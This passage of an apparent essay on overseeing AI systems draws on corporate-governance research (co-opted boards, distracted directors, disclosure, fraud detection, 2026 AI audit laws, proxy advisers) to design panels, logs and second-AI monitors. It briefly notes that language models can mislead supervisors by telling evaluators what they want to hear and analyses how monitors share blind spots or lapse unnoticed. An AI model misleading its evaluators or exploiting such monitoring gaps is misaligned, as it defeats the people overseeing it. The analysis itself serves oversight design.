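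Chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after poor results when more of the directors were co-opted, meaning they had joined the board under the sitting chief executive. A typical difference in co-option between boards (one standard deviation) weakened the link between results and dismissal by about two-thirds. For example, if a bad year normally raised the chance of dismissal from 3 to 6 per cent, it would raise it only to 4 per cent under the more co-opted board. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more, though their pay didn't depend more on results, and their companies spent more on buildings and equipment. The overall share of independent directors explained little of this. Co-opted independent directors were associated with the same weak monitoring as other co-opted directors.

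Chief executives gain co-opted directors the longer they serve, and some may serve a long time because they are good at the job. Coles and colleagues therefore removed the effect of time in office from their measure, and the results were similar. They also used stock exchange rules from 2002 that made some companies appoint more independent directors. These directors joined under sitting chief executives, so the rules also made boards more co-opted. The results largely held. The weakest part of the study is its test for dismissal, which counts every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out, although some probably left for better jobs.

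### What directors can find out

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective*, studied what happened when regulation required some companies to add outside directors. Performance improved at companies where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where information was hard to get. In a 2007 draft, they measured that difficulty by how many stock analysts followed a company, how inaccurate the analysts' profit forecasts were and how much they disagreed.

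Suppose a supermarket chain and a drug laboratory each have to add two outsiders to their boards. The chain's outsiders can soon ask useful questions, because anyone can visit the shops and compare prices with a rival's. The laboratory's outsiders may block a promising trial because they cannot follow the reasoning behind it, or approve a hopeless one because the scientists sound confident. Whichever they do, they take up the time of people who understand the work.

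The results of such a study depend on which outsiders the companies chose. The new directors joined under sitting chief executives, so they were co-opted in Coles's sense, and directors picked by someone else might have done better. But loyalty to the chief executive does not easily explain why the new directors helped in one group of companies and hurt in the other, whereas differences in how hard it was for outsiders to get information about the companies do.

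### How much time they have

Directors are usually part-time, and many sit on several boards. According to *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors* (2004), when most outside directors sat on three or more boards, a chief executive's dismissal was no more closely tied to performance than under a board dominated by insiders. Other researchers have found no harm from busy directors. Busy directors may also be more able, so comparing boards at a single point in time cannot show the effect of having less time.

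Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors*, looked instead at events that temporarily distracted particular directors, such as serious illness, major awards, and trouble or takeovers at another company where the director had an important role. Among about 1,500 of the larger American companies from 2000 to 2013, nearly 22 per cent of independent directors were distracted in a typical year. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that the average board in the study had nine directors, seven of them independent, so one or two of the seven would typically be distracted.

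When the distracted share of a board rose by one standard deviation, the company's return on assets fell by 2.9 per cent of its median value. A company that would have earned 5 per cent on its assets would earn about 4.85 per cent. Acquisitions made less money. The quality of the accounts also fell, mainly when the distracted director sat on the audit committee. The results were similar when Masulis and Zhang used only illnesses, awards and events unrelated to poor performance, which makes it less likely that poor directors were causing trouble at both companies. Distraction among outside directors who had business ties to the company made no significant difference.

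Distracted directors were only 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of the meetings. Most kept attending, so the problem would not have shown up in attendance records.

Giving directors more supervision to do also has a drawback. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg*, found that boards monitored better but gave weaker advice on strategy when most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees.

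### How often a board says no

For *What do boards really do*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) read a year of board minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5 per cent of decisions, and in 99 per cent of cases they were given a single option. Their approval rate is almost the same as that of Claude Code users responding to permission prompts, and neither rate is much evidence of how many bad proposals got through.

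The minutes give a better picture of the directors' work than a count of refusals, which leaves out proposals that directors got changed before the vote. The directors asked for more information on 8 per cent of the issues they discussed and took an initiative of their own on about the same share. In 63 per cent of meetings, they did one of these things or voted differently from the chief executive's proposal.

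A board's approval can also hide the fact that the directors gave in to the chief executive. The 2011 working paper *What do Boards Really Do* describes two boards that both thought the proposed budget was far too high. One made the chief executive write a new budget with large cuts. At the other company, the chief executive said he regarded the board's intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his budget.

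Boards sometimes never voted on the real decision. One chief executive chose a new strategic partner for his company and told the board afterwards, and the directors voted only on the legal papers. Another stopped reporting the company's operating figures when they got worse. His board eventually decided he was the wrong person, and some directors told him so until he found another job. The press release thanked him for his contribution. At least two of the four chief executives being replaced at these companies left under similar pressure, so the boards used their strongest power, but outsiders could not see it.

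These companies were unusual in that ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on results. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach argue that other boards behave in much the same way and cite interviews with directors of large listed companies who also avoided confrontation.

China has required listed companies to publish directors' votes since 2004, which lets researchers see who objects. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 that at least one independent director opposed or declined to support, and compared directors voting on the same proposal. Directors who were younger, held more board seats or had better press coverage dissented more. Directors in their second and last permitted term dissented more than those in their first, who could still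 hope for reappointment.

Dissent rarely stopped a proposal, but outsiders took it as a sign that something might be wrong. The company's share price fell by an average of 2.6 per cent around the announcement, banks lent less and regulators took more enforcement action. Dissenting directors later gained more seats at other companies, as Fama and Jensen's reputation argument predicts. But *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2018) used directors' published opinions in China and found that the market for board seats did not reward vigilant directors in the long run. It suggests that Chinese companies may prefer lax ones. The two studies measure different acts, so both could be right, but a director cannot count on a reward for objecting.

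Some directors leave instead of objecting. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz found in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors* that companies did worse after an outside director left unexpectedly, and were more likely to have to correct their accounts. Raising the penalties for missing a problem may encourage directors to leave. Yang found in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* that directors resigned more often after China sharply increased the fines for failing to detect false accounts. Many of them had dissented over the company's financial reporting before resigning, so an attentive owner could have read the resignations as warnings.

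### The OpenAI board in November 2023

On paper, the directors of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had more freedom than most because a nonprofit controlled the business and investors had no formal say in how the board ran it. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year and supplied OpenAI's computing power, prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team, and the board soon reinstated him.

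*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes the reversal to "superstakeholders", meaning people and firms with large stakes in a start-up's future profits, even if they are not ordinary shareholders. At OpenAI, these were Microsoft and employees the company could not replace. The company's structure protected the board from investors' votes but could not stop staff from leaving.

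The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita made a similar point soon after the dismissal. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) drew five lessons and one warning from it. According to Matteo Gatti's 2024 review in Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend one another's work, Tallarita argues that hiring Altman and his team would have amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders, and that rules binding a company cannot restrain people who can take their knowledge elsewhere. He still thinks AI companies should choose directors with more varied viewpoints than ordinary companies do, and reward them for time spent and for open argument. His warning is that a board's last resort, the right to decide what happens to the company's assets, may be useless if an AI system becomes uncontrollable, so he wants governments to impose legal controls like those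 on nuclear material.

The dispute was about who controls an AI developer, not whether a user can control an AI system, but it shows a power that existed in the documents and failed when the board used it. A board can dismiss someone effectively only if the organisation can carry on without him. The insurer has the same weakness because it has moved its claims staff to other work. An overseer appointed to watch the claims assistant would have no more power to stop it than the insurer does.

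### A panel or a second system as the board

An AI principal can apply Fama and Jensen's principle by having either a standing panel of people or a second AI system ratify and monitor what the first system proposes. The evidence on company boards shows where either arrangement is likely to go wrong, but not how often.

A human panel cannot ratify everything. If three people each give the insurer one seven-hour day a month and spend fifteen minutes on each claim, they could check about 1,000 of the 40,000 small claims that the assistant settles in a year, or 2.5 per cent. Company directors have the same problem, and they ratify only important decisions. The panel should therefore approve new versions of the assistant, changes to the £500 limit and new types of claim, and use its sample to monitor the rest. A second AI system could check every claim before payment. One such check, which Anthropic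 offers for Claude Code, caught most of the dangerous commands in tests where human testers caught few.

#### Who appoints it

If the claims director who chose the assistant also picks the panel, its members may be slow to tell him that he chose badly. Somebody whose reputation does not depend on the assistant, such as the insurer's audit committee, should appoint them. Having taken part in the original choice need not disqualify a panel member, provided the member does not owe the place to the system's sponsor. In Coles's study, the independent directors who were there before the chief executive monitored better. The Chinese findings suggest giving each member a single non-renewable term and publishing every dissent, at least within the organisation.

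A second AI system has no career to protect, but someone still chooses it and sets its instructions. A monitor supplied by the developer of the system it watches resembles a director nominated by the chief executive. The developer may design the monitor honestly but has a commercial reason to keep refusals low.

#### What it can see

The Israeli boards usually saw only one option, which management had prepared. The wholesaler's clerk is in a similar position because she opens only the invoices that the system flags, so the system determines which invoices its own supervisor checks. A panel for the insurer would have the same problem if it relied on the assistant's summary, so it needs the claim files themselves and should choose which ones to open.

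Duchin's result matters most when even the full files are hard to judge. A panel can easily tell whether an invoice matches a delivery. But if an AI system advises on which drug to develop, the panel would need scientists. Without them, it could do more harm than good by refusing sound proposals. An AI monitor could do the same if it received only the final proposal and none of the material behind it.

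#### Whether it shares the system's mistakes

A copy of the claims assistant would miss much the same frauds as the assistant, and an unrelated system would miss few of them. Most monitors will fall somewhere in between. Let s be the share of the first system's mistakes that the monitor is bound to miss, because both use the same model or learned from the same data, and let c be the share of the remaining mistakes that it catches. Then

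share of mistakes that get through = s + (1 − s)(1 − c)

The table again assumes that the assistant misses 50 frauds a year and that the monitor catches 90 per cent of the mistakes it can catch.

| Mistakes that both systems are bound to make | Frauds that get past both |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 60% | 32 |
| All | 50 |

If s, the share of mistakes common to the assistant and the monitor, is 60 per cent, raising the monitor's catch rate from 90 to 99 per cent would catch fewer than two more frauds a year, whereas lowering s to 20 per cent would catch 18 more. A somewhat weaker monitor from another developer may therefore be the better buy. The insurer can estimate s by giving the monitor real frauds that the assistant missed and people later found. This will underestimate s, because it leaves out the frauds that everyone missed. Having people re-examine a random sample of approved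 claims would reveal some of them.

Panel members who rely on AI to do their reading can repeat the system's mistakes. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that company directors have begun using generative AI to get through their board papers and to draft challenging questions for meetings. If a three-member panel uses the same model to summarise the assistant's files, its members may not form independent opinions.

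#### Who notices when it lapses

Large investors are supposed to notice when a company's board isn't doing its job, but they get distracted too. Liu, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring the Monitor*, found that distracted institutional investors were less likely to punish ineffective directors. Independent directors then did their jobs less well, and companies appointed weak ones more often.

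Attendance records would reveal little about whether a panel's members are paying attention, judging by Masulis and Zhang's work on distracted directors. An AI monitor that has stopped working may be even harder to notice, because a monitor produces no alerts whether it finds nothing wrong or is no longer receiving the files. Planted cases test both human panels and AI monitors, provided that someone outside the panel plants them and reports the results to whoever appointed it. That person can become inattentive too, and adding another layer of watchers only moves the problem, so it is better to give the task to someone who will lose money or be held accountable if the overseer fails.

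### Which principals should have a board

The man whose assistant orders his groceries is much like Fama and Jensen's small business. He knows what he wants to eat and pays for every mistake, so a panel would cost more than it saved. When he told the assistant to order without asking, he let it both propose and approve. He can take back part of the approval, without reading baskets again, by setting a weekly spending limit with his bank. The limit won't catch a poor choice of groceries, but the assistant's mistakes don't affect it and the assistant's developer cannot change it. For the £6,000 kitchen order, he could ask the fitter who will install the units to check the list first. A second AI system is worth having if it costs him almost nothing and comes from another company.

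A board works best for an organisation. The insurer already has people who understand claims and finance, and it can pay them for their time. It could appoint an experienced claims handler, someone from finance and an outsider who knows the software, and have them test each new version on past claims within the thirty days' notice. The board should have the power to refuse a version, so the insurer would need to keep the old one available or have enough staff to handle claims without the software. Between versions, an AI monitor from a different developer could check the payments, and the board could check the monitor. A small firm with nobody to spare would do better to limit what its system may do than to appoint a board in name only.

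The city's residents need a board most, because each has only about £2 a year at stake in the ranking of road repairs. A board that cost £40,000 a year would cost each of them 20p and pay for itself if it achieved a tenth of the £400,000 that a better ranking could save. The hard part is appointing it. If the officials who bought the system choose the members, the residents get a co-opted board. If the city draws names from the electoral roll, the members would be independent but know little about roads, so they would need their own engineer and the right to see the data behind the ranking.

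Residents are also unlikely to notice if the panel stops meeting. The council could therefore make its permission for the system end if the panel does not publish its findings by a set date each year. Officials would then go back to ranking the repairs themselves until the panel publishes.

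## Requiring reports and audits

The council can make its panel publish findings on the road-repair system by a set date, but the findings do little for residents if nobody reads them. Company law has the same problem on a larger scale. American listed companies must publish accounts every quarter and a long report every year, and hardly any shareholders open them. The reports can still protect the rest, because a few people read them closely and have a reason to act on what they find.

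### How a report helps people who never open it

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, which trade at $50. A footnote in its annual report describes a lawsuit that will probably cost $200 million, or $2 a share. An analyst at an investment fund spends two days on the report and concludes that the shares are worth $48. Her fund sells the shares short by borrowing 500,000 of them and selling them at an average of $49.50. Sales by the fund and by other readers of the report push the price down to $48, and the fund buys the shares back. It makes $750,000 before costs.

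A week later, a man who has never read an annual report buys 100 shares for $4,800 instead of $5,000, the same price he would have paid if he had found the footnote himself. The free-rider problem does less harm here than when owners have to share the cost of a study, because the fund earns its money by trading before everyone else and so needs no contribution from the other owners.

The fund's profit comes from the people who bought at about $49.50, before the price had settled. In the 1970s the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that some such delay is unavoidable. If prices reflected every report immediately, nobody could profit from reading reports, and people would stop. So an inattentive investor can expect a price that is usually, but not always, about right.

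The price mainly protects buyers. Someone who already owned 100 shares loses $200 on the lawsuit whether or not she reads the report. She benefits only if the managers behave better because they expect somebody to read it.

Other readers act without trading shares. Auditors check the accounts for a fee, journalists look for stories, regulators can demand documents, and plaintiffs' lawyers sue on behalf of shareholders in return for part of any settlement.

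### What the 1964 disclosure law was worth

American companies listed on a stock exchange have had to publish regular reports since 1934. In 1964, Congress extended this requirement to larger companies whose shares traded over the counter, meaning through dealers instead of an exchange. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) uses this change to estimate how much investors valued disclosure.

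They compared the over-the-counter companies that the law affected most with similar listed companies that already had to report. Shares in the affected companies earned about 3.5 per cent more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From the first proposal of the law until it took effect, the extra return was between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent.

The smaller figure is more reliable, because many other things can move share prices over the longer period. Some of the gain may also have come at the expense of insiders who could no longer profit from private information. The 1964 law also brought in rules on proxies and insiders' trading, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the reports. Still, investors were willing to pay more for these companies once the law applied to them, which suggests that a legal duty added something, even though Jensen and Meckling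 had reasoned that managers would publish accounts without one.

### How few people open the reports

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes company filings in an online database called EDGAR. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) counted requests in EDGAR's server logs from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after it came out. The median company's report received nine requests on the day of filing, according to a figure from the study quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018).

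Like the counts of fund families' reading, these leave out commercial services such as Bloomberg. But the trading example would lead one to expect a small readership. Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, examined all traffic on the database from 2008 to 2011. The average user visited very few times a quarter, while a small group used it almost daily and opened many filings. The inattentive majority depends on how carefully this small group reads.

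### Changes that investors miss

Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, tested the readers' care by comparing each company's report with its own report from a year earlier. They used the quarterly and annual filings of American companies from 1995 to 2014 and four measures of similarity. One of them, the Jaccard measure, is simple enough to work out by hand:

similarity = distinct words in both texts ÷ distinct words in either text

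"We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of their six distinct words, which gives 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" and the first sentence share only two of eight, which gives 0.25.

Every month Cohen and his co-authors sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed. An investor who bought the companies with the smallest changes and sold short those with the largest would have earned between 0.34 and 0.58 per cent a month more than standard models of risk predict, or up to 7 per cent a year. When they sorted companies by changes in the section on risks, the excess return was as much as 1.88 per cent a month.

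Share prices did not react noticeably when the changed reports came out. They fell months later, when the bad news appeared in the press or the next results, and did not recover.

This happened with Baxter, a medical products company. Its 2008 report warned that it might face additional charges over its Colleague infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs and food. In the 2009 report, the warning became "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and the pump was mentioned nearly three times as often. Baxter filed that report on 23 February 2010, and the share price hardly moved. In late April *The New York Times* reported that the American drug regulator was tightening its rules on such pumps, and in early May it reported a recall of Baxter's. The shares fell by more than 20 per cent in the two weeks around the articles. Anyone who bought shares in March relied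 on a price that did not yet reflect the warning Baxter had published in February.

The delay is probably due in part to the length of the reports. The average annual report grew about sixfold over the period, and the average across the sample was 44,430 words. The layout probably contributes too, because companies print this year's figures beside last year's but seldom do the same with the text. Cohen and colleagues found that the delay was shorter when more investors had downloaded both years' reports. Investors also coped better when companies pointed out the comparison in the text.

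These results come from past prices, and a trading pattern often weakens once investors know about it, particularly now that AI tools can compare two reports in seconds. But for twenty years, people who read filings every day missed warnings that a word-by-word comparison would have revealed.

### Who finds the frauds

Anyone can see a changed paragraph, but a manager who commits fraud hides it, so fraud is a harder test of reports and audits. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. For the 2009 draft, they went through roughly 800 news articles per case and had at least two people classify each one. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything, so some of the cases may have been mistakes or negligence.

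In about 30 per cent of the cases, the company exposed the problem itself, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152 cases.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for medicines | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
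| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |
| Others | about 5% |

Employees and industry regulators do well at detecting fraud because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, whereas lawyers and shareholders have to look for it. Journalists' share of detections rises to 24 per cent when frauds are weighted by size, which suggests that they concentrate on cases big enough to build their reputations.

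Money also encourages people to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Such frauds are common in health care, where public programmes pay many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues detected no effect from the legal protection against retaliation that Congress added in 2002. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

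Auditors have access to the books and a duty to check them, yet they exposed only about one fraud in ten. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent of those who audited a fraudulent company and did not expose the fraud. The company initiated nine in ten of these departures. The auditors who exposed a fraud did not win noticeably more business elsewhere to make up for the loss.

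The count covers only frauds that came to light, so it leaves out audits that deterred a fraud or caught one early enough for the company to fix it quietly. Auditors may therefore be more useful than the table suggests. They also improved, with their share of the cases rising from 6 to 24 per cent after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom and a new auditing standard in October 2002 that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud.

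### What to log and how much to summarise

Anyone who wants reports on an AI system must decide what the system should log, how much to summarise, who will read the reports and who will pay to have them checked.

A log is useful only if somebody can follow it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that monitoring an AI agent requires a design that lets the principal see and understand what the agent is doing. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose recording the whole chain from the source data through the decision and the action to its effect, with a separate entry each time one agent hands work to another. For each claim at the insurer, that could mean:

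- the documents the assistant opened;
- the model version, the payment limit and the permissions in force at the time;
- the decision, the amount and any work another agent did on the claim;
- what happened afterwards, such as a complaint, a correction or a repeat claim.

The insurer's payment system should record the amounts, because it has no part in the assistant's decisions. Gabison and Xian list ways language models can mislead their supervisors, including telling evaluators what they want to hear. The assistant's explanation of a decision is worth keeping, but an examiner should check it.

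At half a page per claim, a year's log of 40,000 claims would run to 20,000 pages. Nobody would read that, so the insurer also needs a short summary, produced by someone other than the assistant. One page a month might be enough if it gives the number of claims, refusals and complaints, and the average payment, each beside the figures for the previous month and the same month a year earlier.

The findings in *Lazy Prices* suggest that reports should also mark changes in wording. When the developer gives thirty days' notice of a new model version, the insurer could demand a list of every changed rule with the old wording next to the new. A forty-page description of the new version would disclose the same information, but the claims director would probably miss the one sentence that mattered.

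The insurer should keep the full log for as long as customers can dispute their claims, even if nobody opens it in a normal year. When a payment goes wrong, an investigator can use the log to find out which version made the decision and how many other claims the same fault affected.

### Who reads it and who pays

At the insurer, one named employee can read the monthly summary. A yearly examination by an outsider would add a check on that employee, but past problems with company auditors show that the arrangement needs care. As with the panel, the audit committee should appoint the examiner, not the developer or the claims director. A fixed three-year term would let the examiner give a bad report in the first year without losing the job for the next two.

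The committee could also pay the examiner a share of any overpayments the insurer recovers or avoids, such as a fifth. If the assistant overpaid by £240,000 a year and the examiner found the whole sum, the examiner would earn £48,000 and the insurer would keep £192,000. But this reward would give the examiner no reason to look for customers whose claims the assistant wrongly refused, because correcting those refusals would cost the insurer money. The committee would therefore also have to pay a fixed fee for sampling refused claims.

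The city can publish its ranking and the data behind it. Some residents are engineers, and one whose street has dropped down the list has a reason to check the data. Journalists may not look, because they prefer large scandals and the whole ranking is worth only about £400,000 a year. Publishing costs little and is worth doing, but the city would be unwise to rely on volunteers, since the panel's own engineer may be the only person who regularly opens the files.

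### Building an audience for one user's log

The man whose assistant orders his groceries is in the weakest position. His assistant may keep a perfect log showing that it favours expensive brands, but no analyst can make $750,000 by reading it. No market price reflects the assistant's behaviour, and no informed minority reads the log on his behalf.

A user would also struggle to detect the bias from his own records. Suppose the assistant replaces five missing items a year, and an unbiased assistant would be as likely to choose a more expensive replacement as a cheaper one. If four of his five replacements cost more, that is only weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased assistant would choose at least four that cost more about 19 per cent of the time. But if 10,000 users pooled their records and 60 per cent of the 50,000 replacements cost more, the examiner could be confident that the assistant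 was biased, because chance alone would almost never move the figure more than one percentage point from 50 per cent.

Pooling also makes checking affordable. If the bias costs each of 10,000 users £15 a year, they lose £150,000 in total. An examiner who charges £20,000 would cost each user £2, and would be worth hiring even if the report led to the recovery of only a fifth of the loss.

But the free-rider problem arises again, because nobody can profit by acting first on the finding the way the investment fund did. A consumer association could spread the cost over its members, or a regulator could charge every developer a levy and choose the examiner itself. Someone must also remove names and addresses from the orders, because a year of groceries can reveal an illness or a pregnancy. For this question the examiner needs only the items and their prices.

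The developer usually has the pooled records. Anthropic used such records to calculate how often users approve its coding agent's requests. An outside examiner with access to the records could check figures like these and ask questions that the developer has no commercial reason to ask.

Auditors can use pooled logs to find faults that many users share, such as a biased default or a bad new version. They are much less likely to notice that an assistant misread one man's measurements and ordered the wrong kitchen cupboards. A fitter who checks the list is still the better safeguard against that mistake.

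### Audits of AI developers in 2026

In 2026, American states and the federal government began to apply some of these corporate devices to companies that develop AI. Illinois became the only state to require an independent audit of large developers when its governor signed a law on 6 July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have comparable safety laws that do not require one.

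The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to companies that train the most computationally intensive models and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028 each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Every year it must also hire an outside auditor to report on its internal controls and its compliance with the Act.

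The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of such models and must see unredacted documents, although the developer can insist that the documents stay on its premises. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. Within thirty days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

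Under these rules, a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. That first maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

The Act addresses some weaknesses in company auditing, but the developer still picks the auditor, and nothing in the Act stops it from switching after a critical report. The Act also protects employees who report dangers, if their job involves critical safety incidents, and requires an anonymous internal channel for them, but it offers them no share of the penalties. Judging by the evidence from corporate fraud, a reward would probably produce more reports than protection alone.

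Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditing on 9 September, according to the journalist Richard Ramos. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the second as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes. According to an analysis written for the California Assembly, an earlier version of that bill covered only audits required by another state law. If the final text kept that definition, the registry will affect who may perform an audit but will not require any developer to have one.

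The federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that month that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These resemble the duties of a listed company, but no court can enforce them. A company that dropped its auditor would face public embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval.

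Two developers have also promised to admit outside evaluators. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could come across problems in the course of their work, as employees do, which was a great advantage in the fraud study. Whether they could speak about those problems would depend on who appoints them, who can dismiss them and what they may publish, and the company decides all of this if the arrangement rests only on its promise.

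All these measures monitor developers, and the Illinois Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An auditor could truthfully report in 2029 that the developer of the claims assistant had followed its framework in every detail, even though the assistant overpaid the insurer's customers by £240,000 that year. The insurer would have to find the overpayment in its own log.

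## Relying on advisers and standing instructions

An insurer with nobody free to read its AI system's log could pay a firm that reads such logs for many insurers. In the 1980s, large investors began buying similar help with voting their shares. A proxy adviser sells them research on each item on a company's ballot and a recommendation on how to vote. Many investors also leave a standing instruction for a computer to cast their votes according to the adviser's recommendations, or rules they agreed in advance, unless somebody steps in.

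### One report for a thousand investors

Matsusaka and Shu's CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, reports that Vanguard voted on nearly 169,000 items in 2018. Few investors could study that many. Georgetown University's *Proxy Advisors* (2026) explains that institutions faced rising expectations about how they voted, but their business was managing portfolios, and most couldn't afford to research thousands of companies.

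An adviser can spread the cost of studying ballots across many funds. Suppose a careful study of one company's ballot takes ten hours at $100 an hour. A fund that owns shares in 3,000 companies would have to spend $3 million a year, and 1,000 funds with much the same holdings would together spend $3 billion repeating the same work. An adviser can do it once for $3 million and cover its costs by charging each fund $3,000. The largest adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), opened in 1985 and by 2016 covered almost 40,000 meetings a year for more than 1,600 clients.

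The law added to the demand for proxy advisers. In 2003 the SEC began requiring mutual funds to vote in their clients' best interests. According to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the SEC's staff then interpreted the rule in a way that let institutions shift their legal responsibility to an adviser. *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*, another post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that funds care less about accurate votes than about this legal protection and the adviser's software for casting votes. A fund that mainly wants protection has little reason to check how often the adviser's recommendations are right.

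### When cheap advice makes votes worse

*Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) uses a model to show that even an honest and well-informed adviser can lead shareholders to worse decisions. In the model, an odd number of shareholders with equal holdings decide by majority vote on a proposal that is equally likely to raise or lower the company's value. Each can pay for her own research, the adviser's recommendation, both or neither.

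Suppose a company has eleven shareholders. Each one who does her own research is right 70 per cent of the time, and the shareholders' mistakes are independent. The adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, but when it is wrong, so is everyone who follows it.

| Shareholders who follow the adviser | Shareholders who do their own research | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 92% |
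| 1 | 10 | 93% |
| 3 | 8 | 90% |
| 5 | 6 | 82% |
| 6 or more | 5 or fewer | 80% |

If one shareholder follows the adviser, it helps slightly, because the adviser is better informed than any single shareholder. Once six follow it, they form a majority, and the other shareholders' research has no effect on the result.

Even if the advice and the research cost the same, each shareholder has reason to choose the advice. Her vote matters only when the other ten are evenly split. In the simplest case, she learns nothing from an even split about whether the adviser is right, so she prefers the adviser's 80 per cent chance of being right to the 70 per cent chance from her own research. Like a free-rider, she ignores the benefit her independent judgement would bring to the other owners.

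The harm depends on what the shareholders would have done without the adviser. Malenko and Malenko point out that the advice displaces no research if shareholders would have done none. In the example, eleven uninformed shareholders would be right half the time, and following the adviser would make them right 80 per cent of the time. Cutting the adviser's fee can also make votes worse, because more shareholders then give up their own research. A very accurate adviser may instead do harm by setting a high fee that leaves many shareholders uninformed.

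Evidence on company value fits this pattern. *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* found that advisers' influence neither helped nor harmed shareholders who had reason to do their own research, but could raise the value of companies with dispersed shareholders. Dey, Starkweather and White note in a separate study that research is divided on whether advisers do more good than harm.

### How many votes an adviser moves

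When shareholders reject a pay plan that an adviser opposed, they may have followed the adviser, or the plan may have been bad. In a letter to the SEC, Malenko and Shen (2018) explained how they had separated these two possibilities in their 2016 article, *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*. In 2010 and 2011, the proxy adviser ISS compared each company's shareholder returns over one and three years with the medians for its industry. It examined executives' pay more closely only if both returns were below the median. Companies just above and just below this cutoff are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in their shareholders' votes probably reflects ISS's influence.

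ISS opposed the pay plan at about 10 per cent of companies just above the line and 25 per cent of those just below it. Malenko and Shen estimate that its opposition cut support by 25 percentage points. This implies that average support was about 3.75 points lower just below the line, because the rule led ISS to oppose the plan at only 15 more companies in every 100. The difference at the line disappeared in 2012, when ISS dropped the rule.

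The estimate covers only two years of pay votes near the cutoff. The effect was larger where many institutions had small or short-lived holdings and so had the least reason to do research. Choi, Fisch and Kahan, in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, estimated that an ISS recommendation moved only 6 to 10 per cent of votes once they allowed for other things investors care about.

Shu (2024), in *The proxy advisory industry*, compared investors voting on the same director. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely than other investors to vote against. For Glass Lewis, the second-largest adviser, the gap was 13 points. Among funds that bought advice from both firms, those voting through ISS's system agreed with ISS 13 points more often, and those voting through Glass Lewis's system agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. All these funds could read both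 firms' reports, so the votes already filled in on the screen may have influenced them.

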